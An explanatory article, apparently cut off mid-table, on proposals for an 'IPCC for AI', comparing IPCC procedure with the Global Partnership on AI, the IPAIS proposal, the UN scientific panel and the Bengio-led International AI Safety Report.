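# Proposals for an IPCC for AI and the international scientific assessment of AI risk

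## How the IPCC works and who proposed one for AI

An "IPCC for AI" is a proposed international body that would tell governments, at regular intervals, what is known about artificial intelligence. It is named after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports give nearly all the world's governments the same account of climate science. Those reports are scientific assessments, which are structured reviews that groups of experts write to tell decision-makers what existing research does and does not establish. Researchers, company leaders and governments have proposed an equivalent for AI since 2018. The International AI Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now do part of what was proposed. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United Nations created the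 panel in 2025.

Governments play a larger part in the IPCC's procedure than its scientific reputation suggests, so understanding that procedure makes the proposals easier to judge.

### How an IPCC report comes about

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments. It works from research published by others and runs no studies of its own. The IPCC calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning they address questions governments face without recommending what to do.

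A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the working group responsible make the final choice. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they weigh expertise, region and gender, and try to mix first-time and returning authors.

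The IPCC has three working groups. The first is made up mostly of physical scientists, the second deals with adaptation to climate change, and the third deals with ways of limiting it, according to *Inside the IPCC* (2024) by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, who spent five years observing the sixth assessment. IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers, but they may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves.

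Anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, which comes with an early version of the summary for policymakers, the short document at the front of the report. Authors answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers at the end of the process. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its sixth assessment.

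The last step is approval. Government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree, and the authors attend to keep every change consistent with the underlying chapters. The chapters need only what the IPCC (2024) calls "acceptance", which means that governments endorse them as comprehensive and balanced without negotiating the wording. De Pryck, in *Governmental approval*, points out that governments take ownership of a report from the outline onward, not just at this final meeting.

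The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, and produced about 8,000 pages, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026).

IPCC authors also share a vocabulary for doubt. Calibrated uncertainty language is a set of fixed words for likelihood and confidence, each with a stated meaning, which authors use throughout a report. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define two scales. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high), and no percentage stands behind the word. Likelihood is for findings to which authors can attach a probability:

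| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" excludes only probabilities below about two in three. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that and assign no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest each author write down a private estimate before discussion begins.

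### The French-Canadian panel and the Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France were the first to try to create an IPCC for AI. In June 2018, before the G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The two governments presented its mandate that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

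The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, but the Prime Minister of Canada also gave it the job of guiding AI policy and the "responsible adoption of AI". The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft text from May of that year, committed participants to ten shared values, including democratic institutions and the free market, whereas membership of the IPCC carries no such condition.

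Six of the G7 countries backed the panel, but the United States did not join until 2020, by which time the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the name changed because the Trump administration did not want to be associated with the IPCC and climate change. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* used the new name when the United States had not yet joined, so the change looks more like a concession to get it to join than a result of its joining.

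The partnership launched in June 2020 with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The groups worked more on practical projects than on assessment.

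The experts who joined the Global Partnership on AI expected to recommend policy, but governments insisted that policy was their own job and that the partnership should supply tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this confusion for frustrated experts and a shortage of useful output, and blames the reliance on small or voluntary contributions for high staff turnover. It estimates that any new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work.

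### The 2019 plan from Cambridge and Oxford

While Canada and France were still negotiating, seven researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent a more specific plan to a UN panel on digital cooperation co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Kemp, Cihon, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues saw a "dire need" to measure and forecast the progress and effects of AI, and proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI to do it.

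This panel would examine what AI might do in future across a range of cognitive and economic tasks. It would also review how organisations use algorithms to make decisions, analyse new techniques and study later effects, such as those on employment. It would publish full assessments every three years, about half the length of an IPCC cycle, and quick special assessments of single issues in between.

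Kemp and colleagues welcomed the French-Canadian panel and thought that, if it succeeded, it should grow into a truly intergovernmental body and take up subjects it had left out, including weapons. They worried that military AI could upset the balance between states, or leave states unsure of their relative strength, and so raise the risk that one of them miscalculates. They also noted that the panel's access to expertise and information would need careful design, but they did not propose one.

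The panel would work alongside two other bodies. A coordinator would link the AI rules already emerging from organizations such as the International Maritime Organization and the Council of Europe, and would prompt treaties on neglected issues. The precedent was the UN Environment Programme, which had done this for environmental agreements, including the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. A UN AI Research Organisation would use pooled government money to build AI in the public interest and might also do basic research under safe conditions. The panel could therefore leave negotiation and laboratory work to others, much as the IPCC leaves negotiation to the UN climate talks. Only governments make decisions in the IPCC, but Kemp and colleagues suggested following the example of the International Labour Organization and giving votes to other stakeholder groups as well as states.

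### A Commission on Frontier AI

The idea returned in 2023, after large language models had brought AI to the attention of heads of government. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions the world might need. The group, which included Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The proposed institution closest to the IPCC was a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to assess questions such as which capabilities of advanced systems could be used for harm, how regulation affects innovation and who benefits.

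They argue that some risks may require international action before they materialise, and that governments cannot easily prepare while experts disagree about the risks and there is no widely accepted account of where AI is heading. They see agreement among an internationally representative group of experts as a possible first step.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce compared with the literature the IPCC assesses. They cite 234 scientists and 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, though those figures cover only one working group's volume. A commission on AI might have to encourage the research it needed by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a conceptual framework that gave scattered work a common language.

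They also worried about politics and wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers acting for their states. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests would be harder to hold in check, they argued, because AI has no discipline as robust as climate science. Broad representation would help legitimacy but might make meaningful agreement harder to reach. They gave their own proposal a lukewarm endorsement, concluding that the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission with broad political representation might still fail to build consensus and that the speed of AI may call for nimbler, less official advisory panels.

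### Suleyman and Schmidt in the *Financial Times*

In August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) called for three new governance regimes for AI, the first of them a fact-finding body modelled on the IPCC, according to a summary in One World Trust's *Beyond the paradox*. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a similar global panel. It would include technology firms as well as scientists and independent experts, ANSA (2023) reported.

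Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, made the argument at more length with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) appeared on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. They wrote that politicians everywhere had put AI at the top of their agenda but lacked a basic understanding of what it is, how fast it is developing and where the main risks lie. They considered calls to "just regulate" as simplistic as calls to press on, because lawmakers first had to know what they were regulating. They also argued that national measures would have limited effect on a global technology.

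Suleyman and Schmidt argued that governments lacked an independent body of experts to tell them what AI can do now and to make evidence-based predictions about what comes next. They wanted this body to report which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where, and how advanced they might be in three years.

The proposed International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would work like the IPCC, which does no fundamental research and gathers what others have found. Computer scientists and researchers would lead it, with no political appointees or diplomats. It would avoid the conflicts of interest of a more active role by staying out of primary research and policy proposals, and its narrow scope would make it cheap to run.

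Private companies do much of the most advanced work in AI and need not publish it, a difficulty with no close parallel in climate science. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a trusted panel would create expectations about sharing even before any law required it. Where companies withheld information, the panel would compile everything public as completely and reliably as it could. That is a reasonable fallback, but on questions about the newest models, the panel could have only what companies chose to release.

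### The seven design principles

On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a summary of the proposal with seven signatories. Suleyman and Schmidt had gained Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out seven principles:

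- Global engagement: experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere can trust the research.
- Science-led and expert-driven: people from companies, universities, government and civil society produce analysis that is independent of opinion and commercial bias.
- Focused: the panel deals with safety and security and leaves other issues to other forums.
- Impartial: the panel protects corporate intellectual property, so that all the main companies feel comfortable sharing detailed information.
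- Minimal entanglement with politics: the panel takes on no power to regulate or make policy.
- Internationally recognised benchmarks: the panel improves how the world collects information on AI and promotes common measures of progress.
- Independent: stable funding leaves the panel free in its analysis.

The impartiality principle assures companies that the panel will keep their secrets, which is odd because a reader might expect a rule about who can sit on it. The benchmarks principle also stretches the promise to do no primary research, because Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to rely on commonly agreed metrics and to help produce them where none existed. The IPCC can mostly leave measurement to the scientists whose papers it reviews. In 2023, someone still had to decide what to measure in AI, and a panel that helped make that decision would be doing more than reviewing research.

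They left four matters for further discussion: long-term funding, international buy-in, the governance structure, and how to avoid politicisation. Funding problems and an unclear mandate had already damaged the Global Partnership on AI.

### An IPCC without governments

The proposal's governance structure matters most because it differs from the IPCC's. Suleyman and Schmidt were right that scientists write IPCC reports, but the panel itself is made up of governments, which commission each report, agree its outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary. Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC for its independence and proposed a similar body without government representatives.

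Buck and colleagues describe the IPCC's core function as producing a consensus that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. Once governments have approved a summary, their delegates at the UN climate talks do not usually dispute it. O'Reilly and colleagues likewise trace the IPCC's authority to its intergovernmental character, since virtually every government has adopted the same reports. A panel of scientists alone could write faster and with less interference, but governments would have no comparable stake in its reports and could ignore them with little consequence. The IPAIS summary relies on expertise, a broad membership and accumulated trust for the authority that the IPCC gets from government approval. Advocates of an AI panel have since disagreed about whether AI needs that kind of approval.

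### Early objections

The first criticism came within days, from outside the field. Lewis, in *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023), published in the online magazine *Spiked*, agreed that public debate about AI was confused but blamed the experts. His main example was Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI taskforce, who had written that "God-like AI" might destroy the human race. Lewis argued that if experts were the source of the alarm, a panel of experts would give it official standing.

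Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to rely on agreed metrics and indicators as far as possible, which would at least require an alarmed expert to point to something measurable. But the summary contains no equivalent of the IPCC's review rounds and no rules for reporting disagreement or grading confidence. Those procedures help readers distinguish well-supported findings from strong opinions.

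Lewis also called the plan technocratic. He argued that the IPCC was created to end debate and has shielded climate policy from democratic challenge, and that an AI panel would likewise let technology companies and government agencies make decisions in private. He was wrong that the panel would "regulate the technology", since Suleyman and Schmidt had ruled out even policy proposals. His account of the IPCC also fits poorly with its open registration for expert reviewers and its publication of every comment and reply. Still, an approved IPCC summary does settle what counts as agreed science in UN negotiations, which is much of its purpose, and that power deserves scrutiny. Supporters of IPAIS could reply that elected governments would keep every decision. The plan was weaker on openness to the public, since it also promised companies discretion.

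The objection about self-interest is the hardest to dismiss. Lewis pointed to a *Politico* report that an organisation with ties to leading AI firms was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and argued that licences for advanced AI would lock in the advantages of the existing giants. IPAIS would issue no licences, but Suleyman and Amodei were running AI companies when they signed, and the panel would judge the capabilities and risks of their products and their competitors' products. The proposed safeguards were stable funding, a ban on policymaking and a commitment to analysis free of commercial bias. These protect the institution more than they constrain its members, because neither the article nor the summary has rules on which company employees may serve, what members must disclose or when they must step aside.

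## Choosing which parts of climate assessment to copy

Anyone designing an AI assessment has to decide what it will cover, who controls the text, what counts as evidence, how to treat disagreement, how often to publish and where to house it. The IPCC developed its answers for climate change, which is a different kind of subject from AI.

Climate scientists can test their models against long public records of a physical system. An AI panel studies commercial products that companies soon replace and describe only as fully as they choose. Measurement is also less mature in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that rewording a test can shift an AI system's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every situation in which AI might cause harm. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that evidence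 on what people use large AI models for remained very thin, even though NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025.

Catastrophic risks from AI are especially hard to assess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, found that the disasters these models are meant to anticipate have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. An insurer, by contrast, can check a flood risk model against past floods. The IPCC can synthesise the results of many independently built climate models, but an AI panel has no comparable stock of tested models.

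### Scope

A panel can limit itself to the risks of the most advanced AI, as IPAIS would have done, or cover the risks and benefits of AI in general. With a narrow scope, a small group of specialists can study the risks in depth and publish quickly. A broad scope attracts governments that worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it.

The IPCC faced a similar argument in its early years. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, recounts that developing countries objected to a purely technical treatment of climate change and wanted it assessed as a development issue. The IPCC's first chair accepted that many countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and policymakers took part.

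*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written while UN members were negotiating the panel, proposes a broad scope. Its four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. The first group would handle malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, so a government worried mainly about those risks would find them covered in a quarter of the panel's output.

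If an assessment's scope is too broad, its report will have only a few paragraphs on each topic. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) addresses only some of the most pressing issues, and its findings still fall in seven domains, which cover topics such as agriculture, child safety and cybersecurity. Too narrow a scope is more likely to reduce attendance, because governments with no interest in the subject stop sending experts.

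### Control of the text

Line-by-line approval of the summary, as at the IPCC, gives governments the most control. Member governments of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012 and often called the IPCC for biodiversity, also go through each summary line by line, but IPBES is lighter in other ways. It assesses single subjects, such as pollinators, as well as the state of nature as a whole, and its rules include a faster track for some of these smaller assessments.

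The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) leaves the wording of its reports to scientists. The General Assembly created it in 1955, during a political dispute over fallout from nuclear tests. Each member state appoints a scientist to represent it. These scientists comment on drafts and agree the final text, which the General Assembly receives without negotiating it. UNSCEAR's early findings helped prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so a scientific body can influence negotiations without diplomats editing its reports. However, its subject was easier, because radiation doses can be measured in agreed units.

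Morse and colleagues designed a procedure that falls between these two. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would then review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by the same two-thirds majority.

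Voting under the Morse plan would stop a single delegation from holding up a report, which consensus rules allow. It would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on a scientific finding, whereas IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying science. Voting is a poor way to settle what the evidence shows. The precedents the plan cites, the governing bodies of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, mostly decide on standards, budgets and appointments, for which a vote is reasonable.

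### Whether approval makes findings too cautious

Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but worried about consensus. They thought consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that IPCC reports had understated the pace of climate change. They expected similar pressure on an AI panel, because AI companies and the states that host them gain from low estimates.

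Some of that caution would remain even without governments. As Bommasani notes, experts find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so a search for consensus can sideline extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about those possibilities. No government approved the UN Panel's first report, but Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, still found that an apparent attempt at neutrality had weakened the report's definition of AI, which left out the people who build the systems. That is one critic's reading of one definition, but it suggests that 40 experts can water down a text without governments' involvement.

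Government involvement can leave gaps in an IPCC summary. Authors can veto false statements, but their veto is less effective against omissions, and Hughes reports that negotiations have removed whole sections as well as changed wording.

The main defence of government approval is that it gives governments a stake in the findings. Hughes attributes part of this stake to the review of drafts, when officials build expertise by having to read the text, consult other departments and work out a national position. The benefit is uneven, however. Of the IPCC's 195 member governments, about 120 attend plenary sessions and only around 40 take an active part in decisions and approval. The council of 40 states in the Morse plan would be about the same size as this active group.

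Government approval is also more useful when the findings feed into a negotiation. Climate negotiators have a treaty, and under the Paris Agreement they use IPCC reports in a formal review of progress every five years. AI has no equivalent treaty, and nobody is yet negotiating one, so letting governments comment without a right of approval looks like the better default for now. It keeps much of the preparation that Hughes values and avoids the final negotiation over wording. If treaty talks began, the case for a short, government-approved summary would become much stronger.

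### Evidence

An AI panel that admitted only peer-reviewed work would end up describing old models, though the rule would be easy to defend. Much of the evidence on new models first appears in preprints, which researchers post before review, and in documents from AI companies. The panel needs at least as much freedom to use sources outside journals as the IPCC gives its authors. The Bengio-led report already relies on its authors to judge sources that no journal has reviewed.

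The opposite danger is a report that repeats company claims under a UN or government logo. One safeguard is to grade sources openly. Public health does this with a system called GRADE, and Bommasani cites the field as an example of one with a more mature way to decide what evidence is good enough for policy.

Grading does not help with data that companies keep to themselves. Morse and colleagues propose an industry council that would meet at least three times a year, because they expect companies to share more when contact is regular. They would also allow up to three experts with industry or civil society ties in each working group. Companies can inform an assessment without attending the sessions where its text is approved. The IPCC once let industry groups intervene during line-by-line approval. According to Hughes, it restricted the practice after a 1995 session at which an American industry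 coalition and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations appeared to be working together to slow things down.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted a trusted intermediary for AI, independent of both government and industry. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the aviation industry does not have to report problems directly to its regulator. An AI company could give the intermediary incident reports or test results, and the intermediary could remove identifying details, combine the data with other companies' data and pass the general pattern to the panel.

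Jackson and colleagues add two conditions. The main insights would be open to a wide audience, with detailed attack scenarios restricted to trusted technical bodies. Companies and evaluators would also need some legal protection when they reveal a risk that has no fix yet, since otherwise they have good reason to keep quiet.

Readers cannot check findings that depend on confidential data. A panel that uses such data should mark each finding that relies on it and name the body that examined the original data. Otherwise companies could shape the panel's conclusions by choosing which data to hand over, and outside scientists would be unable to tell.

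### Disagreement and uncertainty

The IPCC works by consensus, and when it cannot reach consensus, its principles call for explaining the differing views and recording them on request. An AI panel could instead vote, or make recorded dissent a normal part of its reports. Morse and colleagues propose a combination of all three methods. Experts would agree on the annual report by consensus and include every credible position on disputed questions, while the experts' committee could approve working-group reports by a two-thirds vote. States' objections would appear in footnotes.

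Forced consensus produces statements too vague to dispute or use. Voting turns a split among experts into an official finding, and readers may never learn that a third of them disagreed. Recording dissent can fill a report with footnotes and make a fringe objection look as weighty as a serious one. It is still the best fit for AI, provided that reports state how many experts hold each view and what evidence would change their minds. The UN Panel's members chose "broad consensus" for their first report and did not expect every member to endorse every point. This is honest about the group's differences but doesn't show readers who disagreed with what.

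The IPCC's calibrated language only partly suits AI assessment. AI researchers could use its confidence scale, but the likelihood scale is harder to adopt because it requires probabilities. Risk modellers can estimate these for AI catastrophes, usually by asking experts, but Jackson and colleagues found that few people know both AI and the relevant field of harm, and that small changes in assumptions can greatly change the results. Some modellers have tried using language models in place of experts, which means using AI systems as a source of evidence about their own dangers.

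Applying the IPCC's term "unlikely" to human extinction would give a false impression of precision, but the IPCC's likelihood scale could work rather well for narrower questions. An AI panel could estimate the probability that AI systems will pass a particular test within a year and check the outcome soon afterwards, so it could build a record of its own accuracy much faster than climate scientists can. Researchers can also run controlled trials to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task, then compare the result with a risk model's assumptions.

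### Timing

The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. That range gives a rough measure of how fast an assessment goes out of date. Dividing the months between reports by the months per doubling gives the number of doublings, and raising two to that number gives the growth in task length:

| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
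| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.9–1.5 | 2 to 3 times |
| 1 year | 1.7–3 | 3 to 8 times |
| 3 years | 5–9 | 35 to 500 times |
| 6 years | 10–18 | 1,250 to 260,000 times |

The table illustrates how fast a report ages and is not a forecast. It covers one kind of task, and nobody knows whether the trend would last six years. But even at the slow end of the range, an IPCC-length cycle is too long for describing what AI can do, and the three-year cycle that Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019 is probably too long as well.

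Drafting time makes the evidence even older. If authors stop adding evidence six months before an annual report appears, that evidence is 18 months old by the time the next edition replaces it. At the same rates, task length would have grown by a factor of 6 to 23 over those 18 months.

Producing assessments faster can also make participation less equal. IPCC authors work unpaid, and Hughes found that some from developing countries drop out as the work mounts up, often because they lack the research assistants and journal access that their colleagues have. Delegates whose travel the IPCC funds have had to leave before the end of approval sessions that overran. A yearly cycle with no extra money would probably make these problems worse, and could leave the writing to people from a handful of rich countries.

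One solution is to update different parts of the assessment at different rates. Morse and colleagues want reports from each working group every six months, an annual report built from them, and special reports on urgent issues. The UN Panel plans thematic briefs, which are short assessments of single subjects, between its main reports. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally preferred to tie updates to events as well as the calendar. A much more capable model, a new type of attack or the failure of a key assumption would each prompt a revision. Updating after events makes sense for findings about capabilities, but findings about schools or labour markets change more slowly, and researchers need time to collect data.

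### One host or two

Many of these choices conflict. Giving every government a say takes years, while keeping up with advanced AI requires speed and technical depth. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no single body could meet both needs and proposes creating two.

The UN would run the first. It would involve member states closely, much as the IPCC does, and cover a broad range of issues, including benefits, to give as many countries as possible a reason to take part. Its reports could take several years. Their value would lie in their political legitimacy and in the working relationships officials formed during the process.

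The second would be an annual report, led by independent scientists and confined to the risks of advanced AI. The UN could in principle run this too, but Pouget and colleagues feared that the annual report would lose its speed, focus and independence if one organisation ran both. The two would share some advisers and events, and the UN could draw on the annual report for technical depth. Pouget and colleagues warned against closer ties, because governments might then slow the scientists down and the UN process might become less inclusive. A later summary, *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, allows for specialised reports on other pressing subjects.

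They considered three hosts for the annual report and found problems with each:

| Possible host | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) | Natural successor to the British-led report | Must protect scientific independence and bring in China and developing countries |
| OECD | Strong record of similar work | Less inclusive membership |
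| International Science Council (an association of scientific bodies) | Less geopolitical baggage | Weaker funding |

The institutes have the most relevant expertise. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that other researchers want the institutes to publish joint reports once or twice a year. China had no official institute when they wrote, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

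Whoever pays for the staff also gains influence. At the IPCC, each working group's support unit has been funded by the government of the group's developed-country co-chair and usually based at that co-chair's own institution. Hughes found that this let the co-chair's scientific outlook and research contacts dominate the report. An AI assessment with a single national sponsor faces the same risk, even if its authors are formally independent.

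Morse and colleagues proposed a single UN institution for both fast and slow assessments. Working groups would be allowed to publish preliminary drafts before governments could amend them. The British institute would help lead the group on capabilities and risks, so that its work could align, and perhaps merge, with the Bengio-led report. This would avoid duplication, but the same council of states would approve the experts and, where relevant, the budget. Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep the fast report free from such pressures, and the council's powers strengthen their case for separation.

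Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, proposed a different host in October 2025. He distinguished between producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming consensus, in which scientists argue until they find what they can agree on. He thought that the Bengio-led report already synthesized evidence well but that nobody was forming consensus. He wanted the NeurIPS conference to do this because it drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has unmatched standing among AI researchers.

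He suggested starting small, with a year-round working group and, at the conference, a special track for papers and debates with opinion surveys before and after. The first topics would be technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires some developers to test models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers disagree on what those are. He answered the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists once were too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure progress towards it.

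Bommasani also thought that rival efforts to form a consensus could fragment it. Having two bodies carries less of this risk than it might seem, because several reports can summarise the same evidence while researchers settle technical disputes in one place. NeurIPS would be a good place to settle which tests to trust, but a weak host for a whole assessment, because it has no governments to give the findings political weight and few specialists in labour markets or biological weapons. It also depends heavily on AI companies for funding and attendance. Bommasani acknowledged this conflict of interest and hoped to manage it with rules like those for reviewing papers, but those rules deal with individual reviewers, and the companies would have a stake in the consensus itself.

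## How the International AI Safety Report is produced

Governments can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but they do not approve it. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, can publish over any government's objection. Partly for that reason, the team was able to publish an interim report, two full reports and two short updates between May 2024 and February 2026.

### From commission to final text

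In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a joint assessment of advanced AI. It was first called the "State of the Science Report", according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. As host, the British government commissioned Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, to chair the work.

The UK government published the rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. A secretariat recruits the writers, gathers comments and coordinates edits. Its staff work at the government's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

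Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person, as could the UN, and the European Union and later the OECD also gained seats. Nominees come from very different backgrounds. For the first full report, Japan's came from Sony, China's from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and America's from the Department of Commerce. The panel must meet at least twice for each report. It gives what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy.

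The 2026 edition had 33 writers. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior academic advisers and the panel. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or appendix.

Companies had no such role at first. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), explained that the team had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. Fourteen companies reviewed the first full report and 18 reviewed the second, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

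Unlike the IPCC's procedures, the British rules do not require published answers to comments, so outsiders cannot tell what a government or company asked the writers to change. This is a serious gap because AI companies are now invited to comment on assessments of their own products. Closing it would take little effort.

Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow sources that no journal has reviewed if they are "high-quality", a term the rules do not define. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks company research and preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies, so readers can see how much of a finding rests on what developers say about their own models.

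Every full edition states that the independent experts writing it "collectively had full discretion" over the content, and Bengio says the British government agreed to their complete independence. But under the rules, the chair has the final say, not the group. The rules also forbid policy recommendations, though the interim report's conclusion came close to making one. It invoked the precautionary principle to argue for "an urgent need to broker consensus" and for spending on the risks.

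### Editions, updates and a narrower scope

| Edition | Date | Contributors and panel | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts; the OECD joins the panel | The same, in more depth |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Smaller writing team | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
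| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Smaller writing team | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts; nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second full report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel figures for that edition come from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

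The first full report was out of date before it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released test results for a new model, o3. In a note added to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had done well on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

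The longer-term solution was to publish Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explained that AI was changing too quickly, sometimes within weeks, for a single yearly publication. It also covered models trained to reason step by step, which had improved sharply at mathematics and coding. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed a month later.

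The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The change followed a long consultation. Bengio argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work instead of repeating it. The result is close to the two-track plan that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024.

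The report still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so its scope is broader than the label suggests. But the narrowing removed the first full report's chapters on unequal access to AI and on the environment, although Bengio had promised in 2024 to say more about both. Governments that care most about those subjects now have less reason to read the report and must rely on the UN Panel to cover them.

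### One risk across four editions

Successive editions have asked whether AI helps people without specialist training to make biological weapons. Their answers show how the assessment responds to new evidence:

| Edition | Conclusion | Main new evidence | Stated doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
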